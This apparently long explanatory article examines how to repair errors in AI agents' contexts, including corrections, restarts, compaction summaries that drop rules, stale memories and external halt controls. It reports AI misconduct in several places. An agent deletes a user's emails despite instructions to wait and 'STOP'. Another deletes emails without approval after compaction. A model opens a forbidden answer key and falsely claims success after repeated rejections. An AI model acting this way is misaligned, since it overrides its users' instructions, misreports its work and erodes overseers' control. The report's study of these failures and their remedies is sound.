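Appending a correction is the easiest repair, and it may be enough for a single fact. GPT-6.1 Sol made no mistakes in Retinraj's small test of changed facts. Corrections seem less reliable for small models, which seldom returned to their original behaviour in Shnaidman's tests, and for tasks that the user revises several times.

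The user could also attach the catalogue page that states the currency. This page contains the right answer, and evidence of that kind worked well in Shnaidman's and Tran's experiments, but the agent would still have to redo the budget.

A compiled specification would list the items, the spending limit, the currency, the delivery date and the approval rule. Zhu found no relapses with this method, but in that test a program supplied a perfect list of the rules in force. The purchasing agent's user has to write the list or check one that the agent wrote. In the *DynaRev* study, rewriting the instructions helped web agents more when they kept the record of their work. Keeping that record would save the purchasing agent from searching the catalogue again, but the record also contains the dollar calculations, so the user should ask for new calculations.

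A restart clears the context but not the spreadsheet, which the agent may open and trust. How much extra work a restart takes depends on how easily the agent can recover what it lost. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, measured this with a version of Twenty Questions in which Llama-3.1-8B chose the questions and the researchers garbled some of its interpretations of the answers. After a failure, a restart took an average of 63.8 further questions, checks and wrong guesses to reach the right answer, while repairing only the suspect interpretations took 10.0. The garbling continued after the restart, so a fresh attempt could fail in the same way. In simulated requests for services such as hotels, the figures were 3.17 for a restart and 2.63 for a repair, because the assistant could ask for each requirement again and get a reliable answer.

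### Comparing behaviour with and without the error

The user can check a repair by running the next step twice, once from the repaired conversation and once from a clean baseline. The baseline is a copy in which the user gave the right currency at the start and the spreadsheet and draft order use it too. Both runs get the same request, and neither can place a real order. A third run, from a copy with the wrong currency and no correction, shows whether the error affects this step at all.

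Models sometimes drop conclusions that a correction did not touch, so some of the requests should test behaviour that ought to stay the same.

| Request after the correction | Right behaviour | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| "How many microscopes can we afford?" | converts the prices from euros | treats the prices as dollars |
| "Put the $9,800 total on the order form." | points out that the total is wrong | copies the total |
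| "Tell the lab when to expect the delivery." | gives the agreed date | gives another date or none |
| "Finish the remaining steps." | waits for approval | places the order |

None of these requests is a question about whether the agent has noted the correction. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, show that the form of the request matters a great deal. They gave models long histories in which a later remark implied that an earlier fact was out of date. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, recognised 92% of such changes when asked directly whether the old fact still held. It took the change into account in 71% of ordinary requests that depended on it, but in only 30% of requests that took the old fact for granted.

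The users in these histories never say outright that the old fact has changed, so an explicit correction should be easier to follow. Some of the expected conclusions are also debatable. In one case, dry heat has driven a scorpion indoors and into the user's boot, and the model is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling.

*PACMI* (2026), which studies outdated memories in agents, scores an answer as a failure only if it uses the old content as though it were current. An answer can therefore mention dollars without failing, as with Zhu's revoked function.

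One pair of runs proves little, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the agent uses dollars in 6 of 20 runs after the correction and in 1 of 20 baseline runs. The estimated residual influence is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.47, so 20 runs of each kind are barely enough to detect even a large effect.

### Finding the message to repair

The user in the example knows which message was wrong. Often an overseer sees only a bad result and has to look for the cause. Morosini and colleagues wrote a program called Loci for conversations in which an assistant gradually narrows down what a user wants. After the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates how likely each remaining possibility is and gives every earlier interpretation a score:

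score of an interpretation = total probability of the possibilities it rules out

Suppose an assistant has recorded that a user wants a direct flight before 6 p.m., and the user rejects the one it proposes. Loci assigns a probability of 0.6 to a direct flight at 7 p.m., 0.3 to a 4 p.m. flight with a stop, and 0.1 to an 8 p.m. flight with a stop. "Before 6 p.m." rules out the 7 p.m. and 8 p.m. flights, so it scores 0.7, the sum of their probabilities. "Direct" rules out the 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. flights, so it scores 0.4. The scores can add up to more than one because both interpretations may be wrong.

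Loci starts with the interpretation that has the highest score. It removes the interpretation if the score is above an upper threshold, asks the user to confirm it if the score is in a middle range, and changes nothing if the score is low. In games with a 50% chance of error at each turn, the top-ranked interpretation was wrong in 74.4% of failures, compared with 62.8% for the best simpler method.

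A model may be bad at finding its own mistakes. In a version of the game where Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own questions and made its own mistakes, recovery took 41.1% fewer steps when Loci chose which interpretations to check than when Llama did. A leading model would probably be better at finding its own mistakes than this small one.

Morosini and colleagues assume that the program has a complete list of what the user could want and that the user does not change their mind. Neither assumption holds for most long purchasing or programming tasks. In those tasks, an overseer can search more crudely by removing suspect messages one at a time and rerunning the next step, as Shnaidman did with the user's false claims.

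### Summaries that lose corrections

In a long task, the agent may be working from a summary instead of the conversation that the user corrected. Developers call this switch compaction, and it usually happens when the context is nearly full. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic also lets developers clear old tool results, and that Anthropic reports this alone improved performance on one of its internal search tests by 29%. Clearing tool results is safer for corrections because it leaves the user's messages in place, though it might remove the catalogue page.

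Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary of the conversation omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the instructions were to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. In 44 real programming sessions, summaries omitted 6% of the user's requirements for the product but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. This loss may not show in test scores, because an agent can often recover the goal and its progress from its files, whereas a rule may exist only in the conversation.

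A factual correction such as "The prices are in euros" carries a similar risk if nobody writes it down elsewhere, although these tests did not measure factual corrections separately.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses, with summaries keeping only 17% of users' rules on average. They mostly tested small open-weight models and inserted the rules into long histories, many assembled from unrelated conversations, so the figure probably overstates the problem for leading models. When they extracted the user's rules into a separate list and attached it to each summary, retention rose above 90%.

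A summary can also introduce errors. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that a summary rewords the agent's situation, which can change what looks settled, and that an agent has little reason to look for information it does not know is missing. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded the task as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes.

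That study's remedy is to check each entry in the summary against the original conversation. This should catch the film list, but "the catalogue prices are in dollars" could pass, because the user did write that. The check would also have to cover the later correction.

### Memories that keep both versions

An agent's external memory can also keep an old version of a fact beside the new one. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, built memories from successive versions of 892 real facts, such as a cyclist's team, and reported results for about half of them. An ordinary search put an outdated version first 53% of the time. Choosing the most recent of the top two results put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but left the old one beside it.

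Murshed measured the harm from outdated versions by comparing two memories that returned the same first result for every question. Two models were less accurate, by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points, when they read results from the memory that had kept the outdated versions. These figures are for results without dates, which are the hardest case for a model reading them.

Overwriting the old version avoids this problem, but the software has to recognise that two statements concern the same fact. A common similarity-based method ranked the current version first 86% of the time when every statement contained the full name, and 51% when later statements used a short form. Marking the old version as invalid preserves the record, so mistaken matches can be undone. However, the search has to take the mark into account, and Murshed found that Graphiti, a widely known memory system, does not do so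 by default.

Chao and colleagues traced the problem in a system called LightMem to the moment when new information arrives. LightMem found the corresponding old memory in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of those memories for an update. Their own prototype checks whether each affected memory still holds when the new information arrives. With GPT-4o-mini, the prototype scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for the model without it, but it still took the change into account in fewer than half of the ordinary requests.

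### Files, articles and other conversations

Repairing the context does not change the spreadsheet or the draft order, and any agent that opens them later will find the dollar figures. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, studied how written work passes errors on. Four models repeatedly wrote short articles from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate accounts. In one condition, the source material included the models' earlier articles, and in the other, outside accounts replaced them.

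When the articles came back, the share that contained the complete false claim was 7.29 percentage points higher, but the share that endorsed it was 8.33 points lower. An article can therefore pass on a false claim without endorsing it, by attributing it to someone. Removing the false detail from the returned articles made little difference, probably because the models were still receiving three inaccurate outside accounts for every accurate one. The purchasing agent's user should likewise correct both the original note about the currency and the files that depend on it.

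Corrections also tend to affect only the conversation where the user makes them, because they change the context and not the model's parameters. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six commercial assistants to write messages justifying digital abuse. When an assistant complied, the researchers explained why the message was harmful, and the assistant acknowledged this. In new conversations, 96% to 100% of the prompts that had previously produced such messages did so again. So a company with several purchasing agents would have to correct the instructions or memory they all read.

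### When rejection makes behaviour worse

Many users respond to a bad result by rejecting it and asking for another, which adds a failed attempt to the context each time. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated rejection affects Gemma 3 27B. They rejected its answers up to seven times and then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections and in 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the difference came from opening the answer key.

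The researchers then trained five versions of the model and had each continue the same conversations, so that only the model differed. (The check for the purchasing agent instead keeps the model fixed and changes the history.) All five misbehaved less than the original, but for most of them the drop was about as large after neutral replies as after rejection. Only two clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that followed rejection, by 12.5 and 18.7 percentage points.

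Both of those versions became worse at correcting errors. The one that had learned a joyful character caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original. The other, trained on documents that reframed failure, repaired far fewer faulty solutions and flagged 21% of correct ones, up from 10%. Training that makes a model less sensitive to rejection may therefore also make it less responsive to signs that something is wrong.

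These results come from one model, and the rejections were as uninformative as "Still wrong. Think harder." A correction that identifies the mistake may not have the same effect. The results are still a reason to explain what is wrong and, after several failed attempts, to consider a compiled specification instead of another rejection.

### Keeping the rules and the record

Deleting part of a conversation can remove rules that still apply. It can also remove the record of what the agent had read, which anyone who later investigates a wrong order will want to see. Overseers can keep a complete log for investigators without giving the agent access to it. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history in a file that the agent could open after each summary, task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

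*Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) proposes preserving the rules in a list of accepted constraints that the user confirms. For the purchasing agent, the list would include the approval rule and the delivery date, and the user could carry it over into a compiled specification or a restart. Confirmation matters because an automatically generated list could contain the assumption that the user has just withdrawn.

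Sato also provides evidence that current models often keep constraints without help. In 23 short trials, two models always kept a constraint from the first message through one further request, including eight trials where that request involved restructuring the work. With no failures in 23 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 12%. The conversations were much shorter than a real project and included no corrections.

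For a leading model and a single wrong fact, it is therefore sensible to start by correcting the fact and then checking the model's behaviour. The stronger repairs become worthwhile when the error has spread through earlier work or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Some users can't inspect that work, however. Sato describes a beginner who rebuilt her application three times because she could not read the code well enough to see what had broken.

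### An agent that ignored "stop"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting them anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published her account with a description of her screenshots. Within three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued until she ran to her computer and intervened. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

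According to Yue, her large inbox triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. Wang and colleagues tested a similar task with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing without approval in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30, but also in 47 sessions without deletions. When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction was therefore probably not the only cause. A summary that presented the task as deleting emails may have continued to influence the agent.

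A lost instruction can't explain why Yue's later messages had no effect, but a delay in delivering them might. Documentation in openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, describes software that by default held new messages until the current run ended. If Yue's version worked this way, the model could not have obeyed her during the run, however well it followed corrections. Without the logs from her computer, this remains a plausible guess, but it fits the evidence better than residual influence, which would require the model to have read the messages and carried on regardless.

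OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three of her messages among the phrases that abort a run. Other messages reach the agent when the software next calls the model and, according to OpenClaw, do not stop tools already running. A user who types "wait, the prices are in euros" while the purchasing agent is submitting an order may therefore be too late.

### Controls outside the conversation

An abort command works even if the model would have misunderstood or disregarded the message, because the software carries it out. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a larger system of this kind, which tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring systems send Control Room the job's identifier, and the software that runs the model refuses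 the job's next request for output. The delay occurs because this software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests by default.

This process does not depend on persuading the model. But a halt cannot remove a wrong assumption from the agent's files or undo the agent's earlier actions, which can include many emails sent within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore combines monitoring with sandboxes, which limit what a model can reach, and safeguards that block actions.

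For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be an ordering system that accepts no order until the user presses a button. If a summary drops the approval rule, or the agent keeps treating euros as dollars, the agent can still draft a bad order but cannot spend the money.
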